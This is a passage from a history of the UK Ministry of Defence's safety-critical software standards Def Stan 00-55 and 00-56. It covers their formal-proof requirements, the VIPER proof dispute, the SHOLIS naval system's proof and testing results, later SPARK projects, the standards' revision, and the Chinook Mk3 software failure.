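But Matthews pointed out that the rules seemed to leave polling as the only way to handle outside events. A polling program checks each input in turn, so an event that arrives just after its check has to wait for the next round. Matthews considered this impractical for embedded systems and doubted that anyone would build a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers relay the pilot's commands, under such restrictions. The ban was also stricter than the mathematics required, because methods for proving things about distributed systems already existed.

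The other rules required suppliers to specify all code formally and check it with mathematical methods that were at least "rigorous". Suppliers also had to submit any formal proof of code in machine-readable form so that someone independent could check it. The draft did not require a verified compiler or processor, even though a proof of source code depends on both, but its ban on optimising compilers was an easy partial substitute.

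Matthews welcomed formal specification and hoped these ideas would spread to civilian software, but judged the draft "too fast and too soon". Edinburgh had a lot of active research on program verification, and most people there apparently thought the ministry was naive about what formal methods could then achieve. Matthews also worried that forcing the pace might discredit formal verification. The list was typed from memory and may be wrong in places, but the criticism carries weight because it came from researchers who had good reason to want formal methods to succeed.

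### What a supplier had to do under the 1991 text

The ministry issued the interim standard on 5 April 1991, with 42 pages of requirements and a separate volume of guidance. *The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, summarises the formal work that the drafts had called for and suppliers had objected to. A supplier had to write a formal specification and a formal design, then produce formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Formal arguments also had to support the production of an executable prototype, a version of the specification that people could run to see whether it described what they wanted.

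Linking two levels of description creates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the lower level correctly implements the higher one. The water tank from the first section gives a small example. Suppose the specification requires that a level between 0 and 10 before refilling is still between 0 and 10 afterwards. The program adds 9 to the level L if L is 1 or less, and otherwise leaves it alone. There is one obligation for each path through the program:

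- If L is 0 or 1, then L + 9 is between 0 and 10.
- If L is from 2 to 10, then L is between 0 and 10.

Both are true. If the programmer types 2 instead of 1, the first obligation becomes "if L is 0, 1 or 2, then L + 9 is between 0 and 10". This is false when L = 2, because 2 + 9 = 11. A code proof therefore catches the mistake that a design proof misses, which was the main advantage of the British requirement over A1.

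A supplier could discharge a proof obligation with either a formal proof or a rigorous argument. A rigorous argument is like a proof in a mathematics journal, which leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. It takes less work than a formal proof but, as on LOCK, relies on the reader to spot errors. The team that built SHOLIS, a naval system, used rigorous arguments for the specification and machine-assisted proof for the code.

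The Ministry of Defence's *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991) covered testing as well as proof. Its contents list a clause on dynamic testing, meaning tests that run the program, straight after the one on formal arguments. Even the testing requirements may have been ahead of the tools. Ould's *Testing* (1991) compared them with what was then possible and challenged developers of methods and tools to close the gap. Ould worked for Praxis, a software company in Bath that specialised in formal methods.

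Most of the standard deals with managing safety rather than with mathematics. After the general provisions, 23 clauses concern safety management and only 8 concern specifying, writing and checking the software. The management clauses cover a design team, a verification and validation team, an independent safety auditor and the ministry's safety assurance authority. They also cover a safety plan, safety reviews and a log of safety records. One clause deals with certification and acceptance into service, and an annex provides for a safety-critical software certificate.

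Each of these groups could catch a different kind of mistake. A design team that has misunderstood the equipment will probably prove the wrong properties. A separate team may notice the misunderstanding, and an auditor can check whether the teams did the planned work. These clauses may have mattered as much to safety as formal methods did, but the dispute over formal methods drew attention away from them.

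### How 00-56 decided which software needed proof

Requiring this much work for every program in a warship or an aircraft would have been far too expensive. Early in 1989 the ministry began drafting a companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, initially to identify the software to which 00-55 should apply. It issued the interim version of 00-56 on the same day as 00-55.

Under 00-56, analysts worked from the top down. They identified accidents the equipment could cause, traced these to the components that might contribute, and gave each component a safety classification. They kept the evidence in a hazard log. The interim standard had four safety integrity levels, and the full requirements of 00-55 applied to software at level 4, the most critical.

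One of the first projects to use the two standards was a new computer system for the Royal Artillery's missile range in the Outer Hebrides. Abate, Wilkinson and Richardson describe the early stages in *Safety Aspects of Hebrides Artillery Range Computer & Communications System Update*. They worked at the Ordnance Board, which gave the ministry independent advice on weapon safety. The range's danger area stretched about 160 miles into the Atlantic, and the computer would combine radar data to show a range safety officer whether a ship or aircraft had strayed into it. The worst hazard was a misleading picture, since the officer would stop the firing if the screen went blank.

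The project sorted risks into classes using proposals from Adelard, the company that wrote and edited both standards for the ministry. The probabilities were for this project only:

| Probability per firing or trial | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | A | A | A | B |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | A | A | B | C |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | A | B | C | C |
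| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | B | C | C | D |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | C | C | D | D |
| Less than 1 in 1 billion | D | D | D | D |

Class A risks were unacceptable. Class B required a formal specification, a safe subset of the Ada programming language, and static analysis (checking a program without running it) to verify that the code implemented the specification. Class C required code that tools could analyse, but nobody had to check it against a formal specification. Classes B and C also required comprehensive testing.

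The software needed a formal specification if the analysts put the probability of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 50 million per firing, but not if they put it at 1 in 500 million. Nobody could measure such a probability directly, because at 1,000 firings a year, an accident with a probability of 1 in 50 million would happen about once in 50,000 years. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that some of the figures rested on technical judgement, and Geary concedes that statistics on worn-out components do not transfer easily to design mistakes. A rough estimate therefore decided whether a supplier had to produce very precise evidence. The ministry had to set a threshold somewhere, but a supplier who wanted to avoid formal work could start by disputing the estimate.

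A project could also avoid the safety-critical classification by design. On the Hebrides range, the safety officer kept the authority to stop a firing. If the computer had made that decision, it would automatically have become safety-critical. The project's managers told the competing companies that the ministry was aiming for a system that was not safety-critical. The managers' own policy statement took precedence over the two draft standards, but if any processes turned out to be safety-critical, the companies were to follow the standards "in the spirit". Abate and colleagues recall that the interpretation of this phrase "did cause some heartache later in the project".

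This was partly good engineering. An officer who can stop a firing with simple, proven hardware makes the range safer, perhaps more than a proof of the software would. But the officer could act only on what the screen showed, so a misleading display was still dangerous however the software was classified.

For this project, the ministry agreed that the independent safety auditor could be a subcontractor within the supplier's consortium, provided the auditor had a separate line of management. This arrangement probably avoided some of the delays of the American government's evaluations, but it relied on auditors to criticise a project in which their own employers had a commercial interest.

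### What changed between the draft and the interim standard

The ministry consulted on both drafts and tried 00-56 on live projects. Geary writes that the comments and trials showed that the first draft of 00-56 had oversimplified classification. The 1991 version refined the scheme and treated human operators as part of the system. It also let industries with mature safety practices apply their established design rules instead of doing a deep analysis. This looks like the clearest concession to experienced suppliers among the changes Geary lists.

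The revised standard also let analysts weigh the danger from a weapon system itself against the danger of leaving people undefended. Civilian equipment can often be made safe by switching it off, but if a gun that defends a ship against missiles switches itself off during an attack, the whole crew may die.

The central requirement of 00-55 survived the objections. Sainsbury had promised that the consultation would settle how far formal methods were compulsory, and King and colleagues describe the 1991 version as rigorous and as requiring formal methods on safety-critical applications. Some of the coding rules seem to have become more flexible, at least in practice. Matthews remembered a flat ban on assembler, for example, but SHOLIS contained a little, used only for starting up.

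The Ministry of Defence labelled the standard "interim" because it expected to revise the text as experience accumulated, but suppliers still had to comply where a contract invoked it. They worked with provisional texts for about six years, until the ministry replaced the interim 00-56 in December 1996 and the interim 00-55 in August 1997. The ministry also allowed projects to apply all of 00-55, or selected clauses, to software that was not safety-critical.

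Geary reports that companies also found it hard to quote a fixed price for a safety assessment under 00-56, because they had little experience of pricing the tasks and the amount of work depended on the design contractor's procedures and documents. Some contracts therefore listed in advance the hazards to investigate. Others, which both projects and contractors seemed to prefer, divided the assessment into a series of smaller fixed-price packages.

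### The arguments for and against

The ministry launched the interim standard at its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls that industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" and should not even be tried, but had no alternative. Amey was writing more than a decade later and worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which sold formal methods and developed the SHOLIS software. The hostility is well attested, though. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, written at the time, describes 00-55 as an important forum for the fears and aspirations of people in the field, mostly because of the role it gave to formal methods.

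The suppliers' main objection, according to King and colleagues, was that the level of formality was unrealistic with the technology of the time. A good deal of evidence supported this. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods: Use and Relevance for the Development of Safety-Critical Systems*, observed that formal verification of programs was much less common than other uses of formal methods, and that its main examples outside universities came from the American security community. That community had mostly verified designs rather than programs, and had struggled even with designs. The ministry was therefore asking a whole industry to do something that very few people had done on a working product.

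Skilled staff were also scarce, as they had been on the American projects. The coding restrictions eased the shortage somewhat, since specialists could prove more lines a day if programs were simple. But the restrictions would also force companies to redesign products that relied on interrupts or several processors.

Supporters could point to some successes. Barroca and McDermid mention good reports of formal methods on safety-critical systems at Rolls-Royce and Associates, which built naval reactors, and at the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada. They caution that it is difficult to isolate what makes a project succeed. Amey cites an information display for air traffic controllers that Praxis delivered in 1992. It had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines, nearly ten times better than comparable systems, and its developers were at least as productive as those on similar projects.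 But Praxis wrote the code by refining the formal specification informally. The project is therefore good evidence for formal specification but little evidence of the cost of the proofs that 00-55 also required.

Amey offers another explanation for the opposition, the "guru effect". Managers considering a new method ask their best programmers for advice. Those programmers owe their status to being unusually good with the existing methods, so they are unlikely to recommend something that would make their skill less valuable. This may well explain some of the hostility at Malvern, but it cannot explain the doubts at Edinburgh, where the experts were researching the methods the ministry wanted to impose.

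Foreign and civilian markets gave suppliers another reason to object. In the April 1989 exchange, the same MP asked whether companies would be bound by both 00-55 and the coming IEC standard, and Sainsbury left the question to the consultation. Civil aviation soon took a different approach from the ministry. Carreno (1993), in *Re: UK interim defence procurement standard 00-55*, quotes the civil software standard DO-178B of December 1992, which allowed formal methods as an alternative way to meet some objectives but did not require them. Its drafters had left these methods out of the main text because of "inadequate maturity" or limited applicability to airborne software.

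A company that sold similar equipment to the ministry and to civilian or foreign customers would therefore have to do the full formal work only for the ministry. It could charge the ministry the whole cost, or spread the cost over all its customers and risk losing sales to competitors that had done no proofs. Honeywell and Digital had faced a similar problem with A1. A British supplier at least had a signed contract, but the proof still had little value outside that contract.

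The opponents had the stronger case on feasibility in 1991. No supplier had completed a project under the interim standard, so neither side could say what compliance would cost, and imposing the mandate on an entire industry was a large risk. The claim that it *could not* work was much weaker. The lack of finished projects undermined that claim as much as it undermined the ministry's confidence, and the limited successes at Rolls-Royce and Darlington suggested that at least part of the requirement was practical.

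### VIPER and the meaning of proof

While the ministry was drafting the standard, it was also defending its own claim of proof for VIPER, a microprocessor that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had developed for safety-critical uses. The establishment said that VIPER had a formal specification and a chip design that conformed to it. In January 1988 the ministry licensed Charter Technologies to exploit the work commercially.

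Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who had worked on VIPER's verification, wrote in a May 1988 report that such claims were misleading. She warned that the results could be "catastrophic" if people took the claims as assurances that the design could not fail. A later report for NASA by the American company Computational Logic listed four deficiencies in the specification and concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified. John Cullyer, the former chief scientist on the VIPER projects, indicated that he agreed with the conclusions of a draft.

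The first commercial user was Teknis, an Australian company developing a A$12 million system to control railway signals and crossings. A *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded to a mailing list in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* reports that Teknis threatened legal action for alleged misrepresentation. Marconi, which was making prototype chips, held back while it waited for the ministry to explain what it could guarantee. The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words used" and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed.

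That reply missed the critics' point. They objected to the claim about the evidence, and a chip can work perfectly even if nobody has proved its design correct. But the ministry was right that people were using words differently. Some engineers would call a design proved after a careful mathematical argument supported by extensive checks, while others required a complete chain of formal steps from the specification to the circuit. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, concluded that the controversy revealed "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'".

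Def Stan 00-55 accommodated the same disagreement by letting a supplier meet a proof obligation with either a formal proof or a rigorous argument. Two suppliers could therefore both report that they had met their proof obligations, even if a machine had checked every step of one supplier's proof and a colleague had read through the other's argument. A buyer who relied on the certificate alone might not know which kind of evidence supported it.

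Charter sued the ministry over VIPER but went into liquidation before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on what it means to prove a design correct.

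## SHOLIS, a naval system proved under the 1991 standard

Industry representatives at Malvern had predicted that the interim standard would not work. The best evidence against that prediction is the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS), a safety system for the Royal Navy. Praxis Critical Systems wrote its software as a subcontractor to Power Magnetics and Electronic Systems. The project began in 1993 and took 19 person-years. King, Hammond and colleagues believed it was the first to finish under the 1991 versions of 00-55 and 00-56 (*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, 2000).

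### What the system does

A helicopter can safely take off from or land on a ship only in certain wind and sea conditions. SHOLIS stores the limits for each type of helicopter and each operation, and continually compares them with readings from the ship's sensors. If conditions go outside the selected limits, it warns the crew with an alarm and a message on the displays.

Like the Hebrides range computer, SHOLIS only advises people, but it was still classed as safety-critical. The safety analysis found hazards that could destroy an aircraft or damage the ship, so any software that could cause one had to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest. The designers could not sound the alarm whenever there was doubt, because a false alarm might prevent a helicopter from landing when it needed to. Praxis built the remaining software to roughly level 3, and it ran on the same processor as the level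 4 software.

### The specification in Z

The requirements contained more than 4,000 statements in English. Praxis turned them into a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, a notation based on set theory. A Z specification describes the data a system holds, the invariants the data must always satisfy, and how each operation changes the data.

Two engineers wrote about 150 proofs, which filled 500 pages. About 70 percent of the proofs concerned preconditions, the circumstances in which an operation has a possible result. Suppose pressing a button adds 1 to a counter, and an invariant limits the counter to 10. If the counter is already at 10, no result satisfies both requirements. An engineer who tries to prove that the button always works will get stuck at this case and see that the specification has to cover it.

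King and colleagues list 32 faults that the precondition proofs uncovered. Seven were missing cases like this one, and 11 were operations that contradicted themselves or an invariant. In another ten, the precondition was correct but the operation did the wrong thing or left some result unspecified. The engineers noticed these because they had to work out exactly what the Z meant before they could prove anything about it.

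The team also proved the main safety property, which is that the crew gets the correct warning after the system reads the sensors, compares the readings with the limits and updates its output. All the Z proofs were rigorous arguments, so the two engineers reviewed each other's work. A separate Praxis team checked a sample and found only typographical errors. The customer did not review any of the proofs.

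### From Z to SPARK

Praxis wrote almost all the code in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language. SPARK leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse, such as pointers, recursion and parallel tasks. It adds annotations, which are comments that an Ada compiler ignores but SPARK's tools read. Flow annotations state which data each procedure uses and changes, and proof annotations state what must be true before and after the procedure runs.

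The engineers translated the Z specification into proof annotations by hand. A mistranslation could have made the code match the wrong statement, but King and colleagues report that very few of the errors they detected arose at this step.

The program had about 133,000 lines, of which 27,000 were Ada declarations and statements. Flow annotations took up 54,000 lines, partly because the team spread them out to make them easier to maintain. Proof annotations took up 20,000, and the other 32,000 lines were blank or ordinary comments.

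A tool called the Examiner generated about 9,000 proof conditions from the code and annotations. About 3,100 concerned whether the level 4 code met its specification and preserved the safety properties. The other 5,900 concerned errors that could stop the running program. These covered all the software, because a crash in the less critical part would also stop the critical part.

A line of code that averages two sensor readings, (A + B) / 2, shows what such a condition looks like. Suppose each reading is a whole number from 0 to 20,000, and the computer can hold whole numbers only up to 32,767. The average always fits, so the line looks harmless. But the computer does the addition first, which gives this condition:

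- If A and B are both between 0 and 20,000, then A + B is at most 32,767.

This is false, because A and B could both be 20,000. A test would expose the fault only if the two readings added up to more than 32,767, which might rarely happen at sea. If the readings could never exceed 200, the sum would be at most 400 and the condition would be true. The programmer would then have to prove separately that no larger reading could enter the program.

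Another tool, the Simplifier, automatically proved about 6,800 of the 9,000 conditions (76 percent). It proved 84 percent of those about run-time errors, which implies only about 60 percent of the others. Engineers proved nearly all of the remaining 2,200 with an interactive proof checker. They justified a few informally, because a hardware device had no formal description or because the code was very similar to code they had already proved.

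These proofs showed that a procedure gives the right result if it finishes, and the team justified separately that every loop would end. The proofs were less complete at the top and bottom of the program. One procedure in the middle needed a 315-line statement of its intended result. A full statement for the scheduler at the top, which brings all the functions together, would have been at least ten times as long, so the team proved only selected properties of it. The device drivers at the bottom had no formal specification.

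The proofs did not cover the compiler either. The 1989 draft had banned optimising compilers, and the only compiler bug the SHOLIS team found was in the optimiser. The team switched the optimiser off and made up for the lost speed by switching off Ada's built-in checks for run-time errors, which the proofs had shown to be unnecessary.

### Effort and faults by phase

King and colleagues recorded 330 faults, meaning errors in the specification, design or code that could have ended up in the delivered system. *Fault Breakdown*, a seminar slide, gives the shares by phase. The last column divides the share of faults by the share of effort, for the phases whose main purpose was to find faults:

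| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25% | 5% | |
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, code and informal test | 26.25% | 17% | |
| Unit test | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration test | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Code proof | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
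| Other, such as management and training | 8% | 32% | |

For the same effort, the Z proofs found about ten times as many faults as unit testing, which tests small pieces of a program separately. They found almost three times as many as system validation, the most productive kind of testing. Code proof found nearly twice as many as unit testing. King and colleagues concluded that Z proof was by far the most efficient phase, but considered code proof's advantage over unit testing "less clear cut".

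The two kinds of proof took 7 percent of the effort, or about 16 person-months. With the specification included and management and similar overheads excluded, the formal work added 21 percent to the other labour. That is close to the 22 percent on LOCK, although LOCK's team proved only the design.

### Testing the comparison

The Z proofs came before any other verification phase, so the provers had the first chance to find faults, although the developers and the independent team had both already reviewed the specification. During the proof work, the independent team also went through the specification systematically to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. This is the closest the project came to a controlled experiment. The test writers had a different job, but that alone is unlikely to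 explain such a large gap.

King and colleagues defend leaving out the cost of writing the Z, arguing that Praxis would have written it anyway. Even with the whole cost of the specification included, the ratio for the proofs would be 2.1, about the same as for system validation and more than three times that of unit testing.

The case for code proof is weaker. Code proof found about 17 faults, only eight more than the nine or so it would have found at unit testing's rate. Most of the 17 were possible run-time errors that would have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances. Unit and integration testing found some faults that could have appeared in realistic use, including faults in two small but critical calculations. Code proof would have missed the faults in those calculations because SPARK's proof model could not handle the rounding involved. If the average fault from code proof mattered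 half as much as the average fault from unit testing, code proof's lead would disappear.

But unit testing came before code proof, so it had the first chance to find faults. The team checked a few of the other faults unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof would have caught them too. Code proof also found one significant bug that all the earlier work had missed. Once a developer understood why a proof had failed, they could put the system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons on the test equipment.

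Nobody has seriously analysed how severe the faults from each phase were. The 1999 version of the study counted any error that required a change, even a clerical one. The 2000 version counted only errors that could have affected the delivered system. Yet each phase's share of the faults differs by at most 0.75 percentage points between the two versions, so the stricter definition seems to have made little difference to the count.

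In a mailing-list discussion, *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, one participant asked whether "efficiency" meant finding the most faults for a given effort or having the best chance of finding them all. The SHOLIS figures measure only the faults found for a given effort. For safety-critical software, the chance of finding every fault matters more, and this favours using both proof and testing. For example, SHOLIS had to keep working while someone removed and replaced circuit boards, a requirement the Z specification could not express. Amey reports that only acceptance testing revealed problems with requirements of this kind.

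Amey nonetheless considers SHOLIS good evidence for abandoning comprehensive unit testing on projects that use SPARK. The two faulty calculations suggest that this would be risky unless something else checked the numerical code. Galloway and Paige are more cautious in *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*, and offer a template for the argument a developer should make before replacing tests with proofs.

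It is also hard to know how well other companies would have done. All the proof engineers had several years' experience of formal methods, though only one had used SPARK's proof tools before. The design was simple, with one process on one processor, and King and colleagues doubt they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools and had an interest in a good result.

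These limits matter much less to whether anyone could meet the standard at all, since one success settles that question. By 2004, according to Amey, nobody had reported an error in SHOLIS during sea trials and initial deployment. The industry representatives at Malvern were wrong that the standard could not work, although SHOLIS doesn't show that an ordinary supplier could have met it at a similar cost.

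### Later SPARK projects

Several later projects got much of the benefit of SPARK with less proof. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* describes the mission computer of Lockheed's C130J transport aircraft. Lockheed wrote about 80 percent of the computer's core software in SPARK and did no proofs before the main testing. It relied on flow analysis, which finds mistakes such as using a variable before it has a value. Engineers once searched for an error of this kind on a test rig for about 30 person-days without success, then located it in about an hour with the Examiner's help. Lockheed reported saving 80 percent of the budget for one especially expensive type of testing.

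In another project, the developers of a level 4 control system generated ordinary Ada code and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The code broke SPARK's rules, the late changes slowed the work, and the system did not meet its requirements.

Adding verification late was also expensive at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, according to *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022). The reactor's protection software had about 100,000 lines of code and no formal specification when the regulator decided that it needed formal verification. The analysis took four years and cost £7 million, and the team grew to more than 80 people. A supplier who treated 00-55 as paperwork to complete at the end could have faced similar trouble.

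Automated proof became much faster. Chapman (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, recalls waiting overnight or for whole weekends in 1996 while the tools worked on the larger parts of SHOLIS. In the same discussion, Grazebrook quotes a later result in which a 2013 computer with newer tools could redo the entire proof in about 11 minutes and left 440 conditions unproved, compared with 2,200 originally. Grazebrook adds that this doesn't measure people's time, which is the larger cost.

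The British air traffic control system iFACTS, in full service since 2011, has about 250,000 lines of SPARK. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, counts 152,927 proof conditions. The tools proved 151,026 of them unaided and 1,701 with rules that engineers supplied, which left 200 for human review. Chapman (2016), in *Industrial Applications of Static Verification*, reports that redoing the whole proof takes about 15 minutes and that developers re-prove small changes before submitting them. This largely answers Neumann's worry that software changes faster than anyone can prove it. But the iFACTS proofs establish only that the program will not crash or produce invalid data, which is less than the interim standard required of level 4 software.

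Before the iFACTS contract, Thomas, a co-founder of Praxis, attended a meeting where someone objected to giving the regulator formal proofs, fearing that the regulator might then always require them.

More recent SPARK users can choose how much to prove. According to *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, companies such as NVIDIA now use SPARK to prove critical software correct, but wider adoption depends on choosing a level of assurance that suits each project, starting with preventing basic defects.

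### How many projects met the 1991 standard

SHOLIS is the only project publicly known to have applied the 1991 standard in full. The Hebrides range computer does not count because its contractors worked to a draft of the standard, as Abate and colleagues explain.

Other projects may have complied in full with the interim standard, though probably not many. Praxis built SHOLIS mostly in 1996 and 1997, and the ministry replaced the standard in August 1997. If SHOLIS was the first to finish, any others must have finished later, probably under contracts that still specified the old version. Praxis needed permission from the ministry and the main contractor to publish its results, so another supplier could have met the standard without leaving a public record.

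## How the British requirement was softened, withdrawn and reissued

The ministry replaced the interim standard in August 1997, around the time Praxis was finishing the SHOLIS software. Praxis didn't publish its figures on faults and effort until two years later, so the revision can't have drawn on any published measurement of the effort full compliance took.

### The 1997 issue

The new title referred to "safety related" software. This is a wider class than safety-critical software and includes any program on which safety depends to some degree. The table compares the Ministry of Defence's 1991 text with the one that the Ministry of Defence issued in 1997:

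| | 1991 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Safety-critical software; projects could choose to apply the standard to other software | All safety-related software |
| Tools for building and testing it | Only those that a hazard analysis shows to be safety-critical | All tools and support software used to develop, test, certify and maintain it |
| Integrity levels | Full requirements at level 4 | A separate clause on software of differing levels |
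| Safety of the whole system | Outside the standard | Outside the standard, but the evidence contributes to the system's safety case |

The 1997 issue was stricter in scope than the earlier one. It covered level 2 programs by default, whereas the earlier issue had covered them only if a project chose to include them. It also covered the tools by default, whether or not anyone had found them to be dangerous.

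In 1997 the Ministry of Defence still required suppliers to use formal methods for specification and design at the highest integrity level, along with structured design methods, static analysis and dynamic testing. But the requirement became less uniform. Clause 43 dealt with software of differing integrity levels, and the accompanying guidance showed which clauses a supplier could depart from at each level if it wrote down a justification. Nearly every program that affected safety now had to meet some requirements, whereas the 1991 standard had demanded either the full formal work or, by default, nothing. For most of these programs, however, suppliers could argue against having to do the formal part.

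On SHOLIS, for example, the 1991 requirements applied in full only to the level 4 software. The 1997 text would also have covered the less critical software, with more room to justify omissions.

Grading gave a supplier less to gain from disputing a risk estimate like those for the Hebrides range if dropping one level saved only some of the formal work. But it also created a new dispute over whether a justification was good enough, and the supplier knew its own software much better than the ministry did.

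### From prescribed methods to a safety case

The larger change came with a new version of the companion standard, 00-56. The Ministry of Defence's interim Issue 3 is dated 17 December 2004, and a catalogue entry lists the 1997 text of 00-55 as superseded that same day. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005.

The old text remained in use because ships and aircraft stay in service for decades and their software needs maintenance. The military aviation regulator, the MAA (2015), proposed a change to its airworthiness rules that still allowed systems developed under the 1997 issue to continue under that issue, provided they kept meeting its requirements.

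For new projects, the ministry now set goals instead of prescribing methods. A goal-based standard states what the supplier must show and lets the supplier choose the evidence. The supplier presents that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) gives contrasting examples of approaches that might comply with the revised 00-56 and describes how hard it was to write a goal-based standard for software.

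Suppose a contract requires evidence that the water tank from the first section never overflows. Under the 1991 text, a supplier of safety-critical software would have to write a formal specification and discharge the proof obligations. Under a goal-based standard, it could do the same or test the program at all eleven possible water levels. For a tank this small, the tests would check the refill calculation as conclusively as a proof, and they would also exercise the compiled program on the real processor, which a proof of the source code does not. The supplier could also fit an overflow pipe and argue that safety no longer depends much on the software. In each case, it would have to explain why its evidence was sufficient, including why the water sensor could be trusted.

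The example shows the main argument for setting goals, which is that a buyer cares whether the tank overflows, and the method is only a means of finding out. The chapter *The Use of Formal Methods* makes this complaint about software safety standards in general, which mostly regulate how people develop software, although what ultimately matters is the software they produce. The chapter also points out that a civil standard recommends "formal methods" without making clear what counts as having used them. A supplier who wrote two pages of mathematical notation and one who proved every line might both claim to have done so. Def Stan 00-55 was much more specific, although it also accepted rigorous arguments in place of formal proofs.

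Prescribed methods also go out of date. A rule like the 1989 draft's ban on multiprocessing becomes harder to follow as hardware changes. A supplier who already has good evidence from civil certification has to produce a second set in a different form, which costs money and may not improve safety.

The reply is that goals shift the hard part to the buyer. A project officer can check fairly easily whether a supplier has delivered a formal specification. To judge a safety case, the officer has to decide whether the argument is sound and the evidence strong enough, and the supplier often has more specialists. Roger Schell had argued for the Orange Book's short list of classes for much the same reason.

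A bidder that plans to rely on testing can also offer a lower price than one that plans to prove its software. Unless the ministry has decided in advance how much evidence is enough, it may not discover until after signing the contract that the argument from testing is too weak. A large system also has many suppliers, and if each chooses its own form of argument, the company that puts the parts together has to make those arguments fit together.

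Each side has a point, and which matters more depends mostly on the buyer. A ministry with enough experienced assessors and agreed guidance could probably have got better evidence for less money by setting goals than by prescribing a list of methods. The Ministry of Defence did not have enough of either, as its trouble with eight helicopters had already suggested.

### The Chinook Mk3

In 1995 the ministry ordered 14 Chinook transport helicopters from Boeing and decided that eight should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation for special forces. These eight became the Mk3, also called the HC3. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) puts their original cost at £259 million and the original date for entering service at November 1998.

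The trouble started when the displays for the weather radar and other new systems would not fit into the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit that would have solved the problem, but the ministry could not afford it within the project's budget. It settled for a hybrid of old analogue instruments and new digital displays. No other Chinook had this arrangement, and the pilots' instruments depended on its software.

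Boeing delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met or exceeded the contract's requirements. But the contract did not require anyone to analyse the avionics code and its documentation in accordance with "United Kingdom Defence standards". Without that analysis, the ministry could not show that the flight instruments were reliable enough. It restricted the helicopters to flying above 500 feet, clear of cloud, with the pilot navigating by sight, so they could be used only for limited trials.

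The omission was deliberate. Officials had thought they could base an adequate safety case on the hybrid cockpit's similarity to the Dutch one, and they wrote the contract accordingly. The argument failed because the two cockpits weren't similar enough.

The National Audit Office does not give the number of the standards it had in mind. The obvious candidate is the interim 00-55, which was the ministry's standard for safety-critical software when it placed the order. But the 2004 report does not establish that the helicopters' problem was a lack of full formal proof. It describes a failure to ask for any analysis of the code, which is less demanding than formal proof. A 2008 National Audit Office press notice states that the software "did not meet" British military airworthiness standards. The 2004 report's finding that there was too little evidence to tell is more careful and probably more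 accurate.

The ministry could not easily get the evidence afterwards either. One of the main avionics contractors eventually indicated that it would allow access to some software data. But the National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might fail, because the techniques for confirming that a design is robust did not work well on this older software. The SHOLIS team had kept its program simple from the start so that tools could analyse it. Nobody had done that for the Chinook's software, so even full access to the source code might not have been enough.

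### What the delay cost

In 2004 the National Audit Office estimated that bringing the helicopters broadly up to the standard of the existing fleet would cost about another £127 million and that they would enter service in mid-2007, but both estimates proved wrong.

In June 2004, after considering twelve options, the ministry chose Fix to Field, a project to make the helicopters airworthy and fit for special operations. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), which contain the ministry's response to Parliament, the first costed proposal was unaffordable, and negotiating it down took longer than expected. By then British forces in Afghanistan urgently needed more helicopters. In March 2007 the ministry cancelled Fix to Field in favour of Reversion, a project to convert the eight aircraft to roughly the same standard as its ordinary Chinooks. FlightGlobal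 reported that deliveries would run from mid-2009 through 2010, at least ten and a half years after the original date.

The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* puts the total cost at about £422 million. That is £163 million, or 63 percent, more than the original estimate. It would be wrong to charge all of this to the missing software analysis, for several reasons:

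- The total includes interim work to fit other Chinooks with equipment for flying at night.
- The contract had other gaps. Of 100 features that the ministry considered essential, it delivered only 55.
- The ministry was slow to decide on a remedy. The National Audit Office concluded that Reversion would have been unnecessary if Fix to Field had moved faster.
- The ministry did not consult Boeing about the cost of Reversion, and the estimate later rose by 70 percent.

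Still, the software kept the helicopters in storage, and the other problems mostly determined how long they stayed there. Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the purchase, blamed the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code, according to UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009).

In one respect, the case vindicates 00-55. If the 1995 contract had required analysis of the code, the suppliers would have had to refuse, raise the price or propose a different cockpit. The ministry would not have welcomed any of these, but it would have learned about the problem before paying for eight helicopters.

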